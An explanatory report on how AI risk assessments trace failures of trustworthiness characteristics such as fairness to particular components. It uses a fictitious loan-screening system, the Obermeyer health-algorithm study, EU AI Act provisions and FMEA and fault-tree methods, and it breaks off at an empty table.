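# Trade-offs among AI trustworthiness characteristics and how risk assessments locate failure points

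## Trustworthiness characteristics, components and failures

Governments, standards bodies and researchers describe trustworthy AI by listing trustworthiness characteristics, such as fairness, robustness, privacy and transparency, that a system needs before people have good reason to rely on it. A risk assessor using such a list may find a system unfair because it turns down one group of people more often than another group in the same position, or fragile because a trivial change in the input changes the result substantially. The organisation that runs the system then has to repair the defect, which may be in the data, the model, the rule that turns the model's output into a decision, or the work of the person responsible for catching mistakes. A finding of unfairness does not identify which of these is defective.

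Safety engineers have long looked for defects part by part, using methods such as failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail. Assessors of AI systems have borrowed these methods and linked their findings to trustworthiness characteristics. To understand these assessments, a reader needs to know the policy lists of these characteristics and the engineers' terms for failure.

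### Two official lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size and sector. It covers any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of set objectives. A revision is under way: in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 was still the published text in August 2026. The framework's third chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics:

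- Valid and reliable: evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps performing for a given time under given conditions.
- Safe: under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: the system keeps out unauthorised access and use, and it withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully.
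- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, which they need in order to hold anyone to account.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system arrived at an output and what that output means for the purpose at hand.
- Privacy-enhanced: the design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about themselves.
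- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the people responsible for the system address harmful bias and discrimination.

NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for the other six characteristics, and relates "accountable and transparent" to all the others. It places robustness, the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, under "valid and reliable" with accuracy, rather than listing it separately. Fairness covers more than even results across groups, since a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

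The European list is older than NIST's. A High-Level Expert Group on AI published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) contains seven non-binding "requirements", which work as principles, or general statements that AI systems should have a given characteristic. The table shows each requirement beside the most similar characteristics on NIST's list.

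| European requirement | Short meaning | Nearest NIST characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and can oversee the system | No heading of its own |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Personal data stay protected, data are of good quality, and access is legitimate | Privacy-enhanced; no heading for data governance |
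| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions, and know that they are dealing with an AI system | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is open to all, and those it affects have a say | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits everyone, future generations included, and is sustainable | No heading of its own |
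| Accountability | Someone answers for outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and redress exists | Accountable and transparent |

The two lists differ partly in where they place the same topics. NIST, for example, discusses human intervention under validity and safety. This affects how an assessor sorts findings. If a reviewer approves every suggestion a model makes, the problem clearly belongs under human oversight on the European list, while an assessor using NIST's list has to choose a related heading.

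Other lists divide trustworthiness differently. NIST's *Crosswalk*, a draft table, pairs the agency's "valid and reliable" with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's "robustness". *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) compares five lists: NIST's, the European one, one from academic research and two from test suites for large language models. All five include privacy and fairness, but only the European list includes human oversight. Steinle, of the US research organisation MITRE, sees no consensus on the exact characteristics.

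*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that trustworthiness is a contested concept whose meaning depends on who has the power to define it. It also found that researchers favour technical attributes and neglect the social setting in which people use a system. The sample is narrow because it covers only papers from those conferences that use the word "trustworthiness". Still, an assessor who followed the reviewed papers closely would examine the model in detail but might never examine the staff who work with it.

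### A constructed loan-screening system

A component is any part of a system, or any step of a process, that an assessor can examine separately. Datasets, models, interfaces and human reviews are all components. In the loan-screening example, a lender uses five components to handle 10,000 personal loan applications a year. The case and its figures are fictitious.

| Component | What it receives | What it passes on |
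|---|---|---|
| Applicant records | Application forms, pay data from employers, credit histories | One row per applicant: yearly income, debts, past repayments, length of employment |
| Default-prediction model | The applicant's row | An estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay |
| Approval threshold | The estimated probability | A provisional approval at 20% or below, a provisional refusal above that |
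| Explanation service | The applicant's row, and the model's answers to altered copies of it | The few fields that raised the estimate most |
| Human reviewer | Each provisional refusal, with the applicant's row and the explanation | A final decision, which may overturn the refusal |

Provisional approvals go out without a review. Once a year the lender retrains the model on the records of past borrowers, which show who repaid. The records do not include applicants the lender refused, so the lender does not learn which refusals were mistakes.

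Applicants bear most of the consequences. They can miss out on a car or a course of study if wrongly refused, or take on debt their household cannot repay if wrongly approved. Past borrowers have a stake in privacy because the model was trained on their data. The lender loses money on bad loans and business on wrongful refusals, while the reviewer has to answer for decisions that were mostly made before they reached the reviewer. No applicant operates the system, which fits a warning in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) that the people at risk of harm are not always direct users. If the lender bought the model from a supplier, risk would be harder to assess, because the supplier might measure it differently from the lender or not disclose how it does so.

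### From an error to a harm

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) takes failure terminology from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765:2017 and cautions that the terms' meanings vary across standards and fields. One mistake at the lender shows how the terms relate to each other.

An error is a human action that produces an incorrect result, or an erroneous state of the system. Suppose that an engineer assumes every employer reports monthly pay and writes code that fills in yearly income by multiplying each figure by twelve. Some employers report weekly pay, so the code contains a fault, a defect in a component that can lead to a failure. The fault has no effect as long as every applicant's employer reports monthly pay, and it could go unnoticed for a long time.

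Then someone applies who earns $600 a week. Their true yearly income is 52 × $600, or $31,200, but the record shows 12 × $600, or $7,200. The applicant records have failed, because a failure is the inability of a component or system to do what its users require of it within set limits. A failure mode is one way a component can fail, and here it is "understates yearly income." The same component has other failure modes, such as leaving the income field blank or attaching another person's credit history.

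The wrong income figure passes to the model, which processes the row correctly and estimates a 34% probability of default, where the true income would have given 12%. The estimate exceeds the threshold, so the system issues a provisional refusal. The explanation service lists low income as the main reason, which accurately describes what moved the estimate. The reviewer reads that a person with $7,200 a year wants to borrow $10,000, finds the refusal sensible and confirms it. The harm is that the applicant loses a loan they could have repaid.

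The failure point is the component, or interaction between components, where a failure begins. Here it is the applicant records, although the reviewer made the final decision. If most applicants with weekly pay were under 25, an auditor who compared approval rates by age would see only that the system was unfair to younger applicants.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is that understated incomes reach the model, and it exists before the lender has refused anyone. Hazards can also arise when every component meets its specification. For example, the income code may be correct and the model may have the best possible average accuracy, as the lender asked, but still give high risk estimates to people with short credit histories. Recent immigrants who would have repaid are then refused year after year. Khlaaf makes this point against AI researchers who equate safety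 with a system doing what its makers intended, because safety engineering also counts the harm that an intended function does to others. Engineers assess risk from hazards instead of counting failures alone because the link between individual failures and accidents is often hard to establish.

Risk is the severity of a possible harm combined with its likelihood. NIST's definition combines the same two factors but also covers good consequences. Khlaaf illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with a language model, where the hazard is text encoding bias that harms or benefits some groups disproportionately. Khlaaf rates the hazard's severity "critical", because discrimination or incitement could injure several people, and its likelihood "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten.

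For the lender, suppose 400 of the 10,000 yearly applicants have employers who report weekly pay, and 150 of those 400 would have received a loan on their true income. The likelihood of a wrongful refusal from this fault is then 1.5% per application. The severity is harder to judge, because the lender has to know something about the lives of the people it turned away. A refusal may do little harm to someone who can borrow elsewhere at a somewhat higher rate, but considerable harm to someone who needed the loan to buy a car and keep a job.

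### Risk assessment and risk management

A risk assessment identifies, analyses and evaluates a system's risks. It is part of risk management, which NIST, following the standard ISO 31000, defines as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". Khlaaf notes that people often conflate the two. At the lender, the assessor traces the refusals to the income code, estimates that 150 people a year lose a loan because of it, and reports these findings. Managers decide whether to suspend refusals while engineers correct the code, and whether to write to past applicants. They also decide how much of the remaining risk the lender will tolerate, which NIST does not prescribe.

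A mitigation is a change intended to make a failure or hazard less likely, less severe or easier to detect. Correcting the code would make the understated income less likely. Warning the reviewer when an income looks implausible for the applicant's occupation would make the understatement easier to detect, but the lender would have to collect and store every applicant's occupation, and so hold more personal data.

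A trade-off exists when, among the available designs, improving one characteristic worsens another. The lender faces one here only if every workable warning needs the extra data. A simple comparison with a full-time minimum wage might catch most of the same cases without that data.

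## Why a principle does not show where a system fails

A finding of unfairness leaves open which component is defective. Sharper wording of the fairness principle would not help, because the difficulty comes from the way assessors measure trustworthiness characteristics. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A characteristic such as fairness belongs to a whole system in the setting where people use it.
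2. Assessors measure the characteristic with an aggregate, a figure that sums up many final outcomes.
3. Faults in different components can produce the same figure.
4. So the figure does not identify the faulty component.

### A property of the whole system

NIST describes all the characteristics on its list as "socio-technical", meaning that they depend on both the technology and the people and organisations around it. For example, the fairness of the lender's model depends on how the lender uses its estimates. With a threshold of 20%, the system may refuse many applicants who would have repaid, far more than with a threshold of 40%. If the lender instead used the estimates to decide whom to offer free budgeting advice, a high estimate would benefit the applicant.

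In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of software that AI agents write. They reviewed 33 philosophy papers on these agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and drew out the implications for engineering teams. An agent that adds a feature also determines how long the feature keeps personal data, whether that data goes into log files and whether a new screen works with a screen reader. Cheong and colleagues argue that a team cannot confine ethical concerns to a separate module, because choices like these arise throughout ordinary engineering work.

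Even when a failure seems to belong to a single component, a measure of the whole system does not show which one. If the lender left its applicant database open to the internet, an assessor who found the open database would know where privacy had failed. A count of applicants whose data had leaked would not show this, because a dishonest employee or a careless supplier could equally have caused the leak.

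### One figure, three possible faults

Suppose 1,000 long-term residents and 1,000 recent immigrants apply to the lender, and all 2,000 would repay. The lender approves 80% of the residents and 60% of the immigrants. Comparing approval rates among applicants who would repay is a standard way to measure fairness. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain it under the name "equality of opportunity" in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020). Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the article in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader.

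Three quite different faults could produce the gap:

- Missing records. Credit histories from abroad do not reach the lender, so the field is blank for many immigrants and the model treats a blank as a bad sign.
- A biased training label. The label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. The lender has been marking any borrower with a late payment as a defaulter, and immigrants who paid from foreign accounts often paid late because the transfers were slow, although they repaid everything.
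- Uneven overrides. The reviewer overturns refusals for residents and lets refusals for immigrants stand.

The final approval rate is *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*, where *p* is the share of a group's applicants whom the system provisionally approves and *r* is the share of refusals that the reviewer overturns. Many pairs of *p* and *r* give a final rate of 60%. The table shows how each fault can lead to the same result.

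| Fault | Provisional approvals: residents, immigrants | Refusals overturned: residents, immigrants | Final approvals: residents, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | 750, 500 | 50, 100 | 800, 600 |
| Biased training label | 750, 500 | 50, 100 | 800, 600 |
| Uneven overrides | 600, 600 | 200, 0 | 800, 600 |

An assessor who also counts provisional approvals can distinguish a fault by the reviewer from missing records or a biased label. The assessor still cannot tell which of those two is responsible, because both act before the provisional decision and lower the number of provisional approvals by the same amount. Each further measurement inside the system rules out some explanations, but an assessor who sees only final decisions has no such measurements.

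Kusner and Loftus point out that many different causal structures can generate the same data, so an analyst usually cannot tell from the data alone which structure is right. In their example, a dataset on visa decisions could look identical whether or not religion affected the decisions. To find out, the analyst needs something more, such as an experiment or expert knowledge of how the process works.

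The lender has no repayment records for the people it refuses, so it could estimate the 60% figure only by lending to a random sample of them or by getting their later repayment histories from other lenders. It must also decide what counts as repaying. If it used its own faulty label to identify "creditworthy" applicants, the calculation would leave out many of the immigrants it had wronged, and the gap would look smaller than it is.

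### Replacing one component at a time

To locate the failure, an assessor can replace one component with a repaired version and run the same applicants through the system again, keeping everything else fixed. If the gap closes, the assessor has good evidence that the failure begins in that component. If it stays open, the assessor restores the original and tries another component.

At the lender, an assessor obtains the missing credit histories for the 1,000 immigrants and adds them to the data. The assessor also corrects the label so that it marks past borrowers as defaulters only if they failed to repay, and retrains the model on it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the reviewer now confirms every refusal in both groups.

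| Version of the system | Creditworthy immigrants approved |
|---|---|
| Original | 60% |
| Records repaired | 70% |
| Label repaired | 62% |
| Both repaired | 80% |

One repair alone raises the rate by ten points and the other by two, so adding the gains would bring it to 72%. Making both repairs brings it to 80%. The extra eight points appear only when the lender makes both repairs, because they are 80 people for whom either fault alone is enough to cause a refusal.

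One applicant has a true default risk of 15%. The blank credit history adds nine percentage points to the model's estimate and the biased label adds seven, for a total of 31%. Repairing only the records lowers the estimate to 22%, and repairing only the label lowers it to 24%, both still above the 20% threshold. Repairing both lowers it to 15%. The effects of the two faults on the estimate add together, but approval depends on which side of the threshold the estimate falls, so approvals do not rise in proportion to the repairs.

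An assessor therefore needs a convention to decide how much of the gap each component causes. If the lender repairs the records first, that repair closes 10 points of the gap and repairing the label closes the other 10. If it starts with the label, that repair closes 2 points and repairing the records closes 18. The assessor can average over the two orders, a method known in game theory as the Shapley value, and attribute 14 points to the records and 6 to the label. The average is a reasonable way to divide the gap, but it does not predict how much the lender will gain from its next repair.

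A lender that tested only one replacement at a time would see a gain of two points from replacing the label. It could then wrongly judge the label nearly harmless, repair only the records and stop at 70%.

The test also has practical limits. It needs a repaired version of each component, which for the records means collecting real credit histories from abroad. The number of combinations doubles with each component, so testing all five of the lender's components would require 32 versions of the system, some with a newly trained model. The human reviewer is especially hard to test, because a person may remember an application they have already seen. An assessor will usually have to choose a few combinations, and so needs some idea beforehand of which components are likely to matter.

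### A health algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) located a fault in much this way. US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial algorithms to find those patients. The study examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The system automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and it prompted doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

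Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so the disparity could not be fixed by removing it.

The developers had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs, and patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs regardless of race. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who made only this comparison would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of costs understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues link the lower costs to barriers such as transport and work commitments, and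 to discrimination and lower trust in the health system.

To test the label, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
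| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label while keeping the method and inputs the same nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. This is strong evidence that the label was a failure point. The inputs could also be one, because they came from insurance claims, and people who see doctors less often may have fewer diagnoses on file. The experiments did not test better input data.

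The study's best-known figures come from a simulation that measured the size of the disparity, not from the label experiments, which tested a cause. To simulate a world without the health gap, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No retrained model produced the 46.5% figure, although people sometimes take it for the result of correcting the algorithm's target. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict in advance.

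The researchers also examined how doctors affected enrolment. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, it would have been 26.9%. So the doctors did not create the disparity, but their review did little to correct it.

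The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on data from 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. It worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health and cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, from 48,772 to 7,758, or by 84%.

How far back an assessor traces a failure depends on where they draw the system's boundary. If the boundary includes only the algorithm, the failure is in the label. A wider boundary also includes the differences in spending that made it a bad label. Those differences arose in clinics and households years earlier, and changing the software will not remove them.

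### The gap between principles and practice

The lender could have adopted every principle on the European list and still not have found the fault in its system. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers found that many resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Medicine turns such principles into daily practice through licensing schemes, ethics committees and long experience of difficult cases. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that AI development has no methods with a comparable record in real projects.

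A team that begins with "be fair" first derives a norm, perhaps that equally creditworthy applicants should have equal chances of approval, and then a requirement, such as a gap in their approval rates of no more than two percentage points. Mittelstadt holds that the team has to justify each step separately, because agreeing on the principle does not mean agreeing on the requirement. Another team could accept the same principle and demand equal approval rates for all applicants, whether or not they would repay. Some design methods take values into account, but they mostly organise discussion among the people involved, and researchers have tried them largely in universities.

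This gap comes earlier in the process than the lender's problem. The lender already has a precise requirement and knows that its system violates it, so even a perfect method for turning principles into requirements would leave it with the same three possible causes. Mittelstadt comes closer to the lender's problem when he notes that people can rarely trace a problem back to one team member or one action, because many people and actions shaped the system's design, training and configuration.

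Later work suggests that the complaint was widely shared and is still partly true. Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI*, reviewed 27 studies and listed vague principles and a lack of ethical knowledge among the main obstacles to ethical AI. Most of those studies date from 2020, so they describe an early period. In 2026, Cheong and colleagues still listed as an open research question how to turn the ethical principles in a coding agent's configuration into constraints that a team can verify. The health study, however, went from a general idea of fairness to a specific measure and then to a repair. Mittelstadt recommends this kind of work, in which researchers study systems in use and build up precedents.

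In July 2020, the European expert group behind the seven requirements published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) to make them practical. ALTAI is a self-assessment questionnaire with a set of questions for each requirement. Some questions concern particular components, for example whether the data represent the people the system will affect, but the arrangement by requirement is a drawback for anyone looking for a fault. The lender would record its approval gap under non-discrimination, its missing histories under data governance and its reviewer's habits under human oversight, and nothing in that arrangement would link the gap to either cause.

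A questionnaire also depends on who fills it in. A lender could truthfully answer that a human reviews every refusal without having counted how often the reviewer overturns one. Mittelstadt cites research showing that professionals often treat codes of ethics as checklists, and that codes change behaviour only when organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture. Those studies concern professional codes in general and predate ALTAI, so they justify caution about it but are not direct evidence against it.

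### How principles help the search

A principle sets a goal and is not meant to find faults, but assessors need some goal to judge whether a result is a fault. The health algorithm looked nearly even-handed when judged by whether patients with equal scores had equal costs. The researchers found the fault because they held that the programme should serve patients according to their health needs. Without that goal, they would have had no reason to call a correctly predicted cost a failure.

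Results by subgroup also narrow the search. NIST suggests that accuracy measurements may break results down for different segments of the data. Suppose the lender splits its 1,000 creditworthy immigrants by whether their credit history is present:

| Credit history | Applicants | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 500 | 375 | 75% |
| Blank | 500 | 225 | 45% |

Nearly all of the shortfall against the residents' 80% is now among people with blank histories, so a sensible assessor would look at the records next. But the breakdown would not show that the biased label also blocks many of the same people. In the replacement test, 80 of the refused applicants needed both repairs, and all 80 could easily be in the blank-history row. Smaller subgroups would give more detail, but each would have fewer people and a less certain rate.

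Transparency is arguably the characteristic most likely to help locate a failure. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily fair or accurate, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. It recommends tracking where training data came from, and says that linking a system's decisions to subsets of that data can help with transparency and accountability. The health study supports this. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions, the outcome it was predicting and the patients' later health. They write that without access to the training data, objective and method, researchers can only guess at the mechanism behind a disparity.

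Access makes the tests possible but does not ensure that anyone runs them. The lender owns every component of its system and could inspect any of them today, but it has not yet done so. A transparency principle also does not specify what to disclose. Many readers would accept an explanation for each refused applicant as satisfying the principle, but the assessor needs a log of every provisional decision and every override.

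### What official texts require and omit

NIST describes where problems can come from but leaves the method of finding them to the organisation. Its chapter on trustworthiness traces bias to datasets, to organisational practices across the system's life and to the way people interpret a system's output. It leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. According to NIST, an analysis can show that two characteristics conflict, and by how much, but the organisation has to decide what to do in light of the values at stake, and its decision should be transparent and justifiable.

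The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law and imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 9 requires the provider of such a system, broadly the organisation that develops it or markets it under its own name, to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, address them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. It must also consider how the Act's requirements interact and find an "appropriate balance". The article does not specify what makes a balance appropriate or provide a technique for tracing a risk to a component.

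Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It comes closer to an engineer's view of failure because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. It suggests remedies such as backup plans, but a provider could install a backup and partly comply without finding out which component tends to fail.

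The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act from 27 July 2026 and left the wording of Articles 9 and 15 alone. It did change the rules on sensitive data, which matter to anyone testing for unfairness. Article 10(5) used to let providers of high-risk systems process data such as ethnic origin in order to detect and correct bias. The amendment deleted that paragraph and put a broader Article 4a in its place, which also covers providers of other AI systems and organisations that use systems they did not build. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the main conditions are these:

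- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation pseudonymises the data, restricts access to it and documents who uses it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.

These conditions settle one conflict between fairness and privacy in some detail and affect the replacement test. The lender could rerun its system with applicants' ethnic origin attached if less sensitive data would not be enough. It would have trouble giving that data to an outside assessor and would have to delete it after the repair. If the gap returned two years later, a new assessor could not rerun the old cases by ethnic group to see what had changed.

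The amendment also brought the engineers' term "failure modes" into the Act. Under the new Article 25(2), when another company takes over the role of provider, for instance by substantially modifying a high-risk system, the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes". This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The duty also covers only what is known, so a provider that has never analysed its components may have little to pass on. The Act does not define a failure mode or explain how to look for one.

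Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses for which the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products covered by EU product safety law, the rules start on 2 August 2028. A system that a private lender already has in service when the rules start is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Article 4a already applies, so the lender can lawfully start searching for bias before it has to.

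The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, and the European Union cites delays in preparing them as one reason for the postponement. The international standard ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts the general risk management process of ISO 31000 to AI, but it is guidance and does not require any particular technique. For now, the lender has to choose its own method for tracing an approval gap to a faulty component. One option is failure mode and effects analysis, which safety engineers have already tested in other industries.

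## How failure mode and effects analysis works on an AI system

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each component of a system can fail and follows each failure up to its consequences for the system. In *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, Barsalou (2022) traces the method to a US military standard from 1949 and credits Ford with bringing it to the car industry in the 1970s. SAE International's standard *SAE1025 Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) covers software and processes as well as product design.

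### From a list of functions to a score

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American industry body, and the VDA, the German car industry's association, merged their separate FMEA manuals into one handbook. AIAG (2019) announced it as a seven-step approach, and VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from the German association's quality centre, describes the content of each step. At the lender, the steps would go roughly as follows:

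1. Planning. The team sets the limits of the analysis. If it includes only the model, it will never examine the human reviewer.
2. Structure. The team draws the five components and what passes between them.
3. Function. It writes down what each component has to do. The applicant records, for example, have to supply each applicant's true yearly income.
4. Failure. For each function, it lists failure modes, with the causes and effects of each.
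5. Risk. It records the controls already in place and scores each failure mode.
6. Optimisation. It chooses mitigations, gives each one an owner and a deadline, and confirms that they worked.
7. Documentation. It reports the results to managers and others who need them.

The weekly-pay fault would take up one row of the lender's sheet:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and function | Applicant records: supply true yearly income |
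| Failure mode | Understates yearly income |
| Cause | Code multiplies weekly pay by twelve |
| Effect | A creditworthy applicant loses a loan |
| Current control | Reviewer reads each provisional refusal |

Barsalou points out that the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on its place in the causal chain. An understated income is a failure mode when the team analyzes the records, but it would be a cause in a row about the model.

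The team then gives the row three scores from 1 to 10, for occurrence (*O*), severity (*S*) and detection (*D*). Their product is the risk priority number, RPN = *O* × *S* × *D*, which runs from 1 to 1,000. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) uses scales from radiotherapy, in which an occurrence score of 1 means a frequency below 0.01% and a score of 10 means a frequency above 5%. Severity runs from no effect to a catastrophe. A detection score of 10 means that staff catch the failure in at most 20% of cases.

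A high detection score means that a failure is hard to detect, though it is easy to assume the opposite. The team multiplies the three scores to get the RPN, so each score has to rise as the risk gets worse. If a high score meant easy detection, installing a better alarm would raise the RPN. Mercolli and colleagues call *D* the "lack of detectability", which is clearer.

Suppose the lender's team settles on a severity of 6. It gives occurrence a 9, because the fault understates the income of 4% of applicants, and detection a 9, because the reviewer sees the same wrong figure that the model uses. It then considers two mitigations: correcting the code and comparing each income with full-time earnings at the minimum wage.

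| Version of the system | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 6 | 9 | 486 |
| Wage check added | 9 | 6 | 3 | 162 |
| Code corrected | 2 | 6 | 9 | 108 |
| Both | 2 | 6 | 3 | 36 |

Severity stays at 6 because a lost loan does the same harm to the applicant however rarely it happens. The lender would have to change what follows a refusal to lower it, for instance by offering a quick appeal. The new scores are forecasts until someone counts how many understated incomes still get through.

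Teams differ on whether to count existing controls in the first round of scoring. The automotive form lists them before scoring. Mercolli and colleagues leave them out of the first round to avoid biasing the scores, then add them later. A detection score of 9 may therefore describe a system with its controls on one sheet and without them on another.

### A medical-imaging system

Mercolli and colleagues, who work at Bern University Hospital, applied the method to a simplified hospital process. A scanner produces an image, an AI system marks possible tumours, and physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment. The scores are the researchers' own estimates for a generic process, not counts of failures at a hospital. These are some of the rows:

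| Step | Cause of failure | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| AI system | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| AI system | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Interpretation | Faulty AI output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| Interpretation | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Interpretation | Poor reading conditions | 2 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
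| Treatment decision | Miscommunication | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |

The non-robust model has the highest RPN, eight times that of improper input. Its occurrence score is 1.5 times as high, its severity score 1.6 times and its detection score 3.3 times. Its detection score is also ten times that of hardware failure. The model ranks first mainly because its mistakes are hard to notice. If it misses a tumour, the image it returns may look normal, whereas broken hardware is obvious and input of the wrong kind tends to produce output that looks wrong.

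The detection score of 10 also rests on an assumption. Mercolli and colleagues chose it by assuming that the hospital knew nothing about the model's robustness, and they advise any hospital in that position to give the model high scores. A hospital that trusts the model's certification as a medical device, or has tested the model itself, may give it a lower score. Two hospitals could therefore both follow the method correctly and give the same model very different RPNs.

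The hospital can lower a high RPN without replacing the model. Mercolli and colleagues suggest better training for clinicians, enough time to read each image and a second signature on decisions. If these measures lowered the detection score from 10 to 3, the RPN would fall from 240 to 72. The hospital can also test the model regularly on corrupted or deliberately misleading images, which may justify a lower occurrence score.

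### Working down from one unwanted event

FMEA examines failures one at a time, so it does not show well which failures must occur together to harm someone. Mercolli and colleagues therefore add a fault tree, which starts from a single unwanted event and works down to its possible causes. Bell Laboratories introduced fault tree analysis in 1962 to assess a missile launch control system, according to *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

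Two kinds of gate connect the events in a tree. Under an "or" gate, any one cause is enough. If two independent causes have probabilities *p* and *q*, the event above them has probability *p* + *q* − *pq*. Under an "and" gate, all the causes must occur together, and for two independent causes the probability is *pq*. In the hospital's tree, a wrong prescription due to the AI system occurs only if the system gives a wrong output and physicians fail to notice it. Mercolli and colleagues treat "and" gates as safety features and recommend starting quality checks at the "or" gates, where a single error can cause the event above.

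The protection is weaker if the causes are connected. At the lender, the weekly-pay fault leads to a wrongful provisional refusal in 1.5% of applications. If the reviewer misses 80% of wrongful refusals overall, multiplying the two rates suggests that 1.2% of applications are still wrongly refused after review. But the reviewer sees the same understated income that the model used and will probably miss nearly all of these refusals, so the true figure is probably close to 1.5%.

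Each tree covers only one top event, so the lender would need another for leaked applicant data. CSIRO adds that trees grow unwieldy for large systems and can barely represent time, which matters for a lender that retrains its model every year. A fault tree is the more natural starting point for a known problem, such as the gap in approval rates between residents and immigrants, because the unwanted event has already been identified. FMEA is more useful for failures nobody has seen yet.

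### Failures during development

The hospital's analysis treats the model as one step in a process and groups the causes of its failure under three headings. A developer needs more detail about where in the making of the model a fault could enter. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the ML FMEA*, adapted the version of FMEA that manufacturers use for production lines. The authors, from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland, treat the development of a machine-learning model as the production line and the model as its product. Their line has eleven steps:

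1. Specify which data the model needs
2. Gather the data
3. Import them into storage
4. Check their quality
5. Preprocess them, which means cleaning them and converting them for training
6. Train the model
7. Adjust its settings
8. Examine its performance and errors
9. Put it into service
10. Confirm that it works on unseen data
11. Study feedback from its use

Schmitt and colleagues publish an open-source template with four columns already filled in. One row looks like this:

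| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
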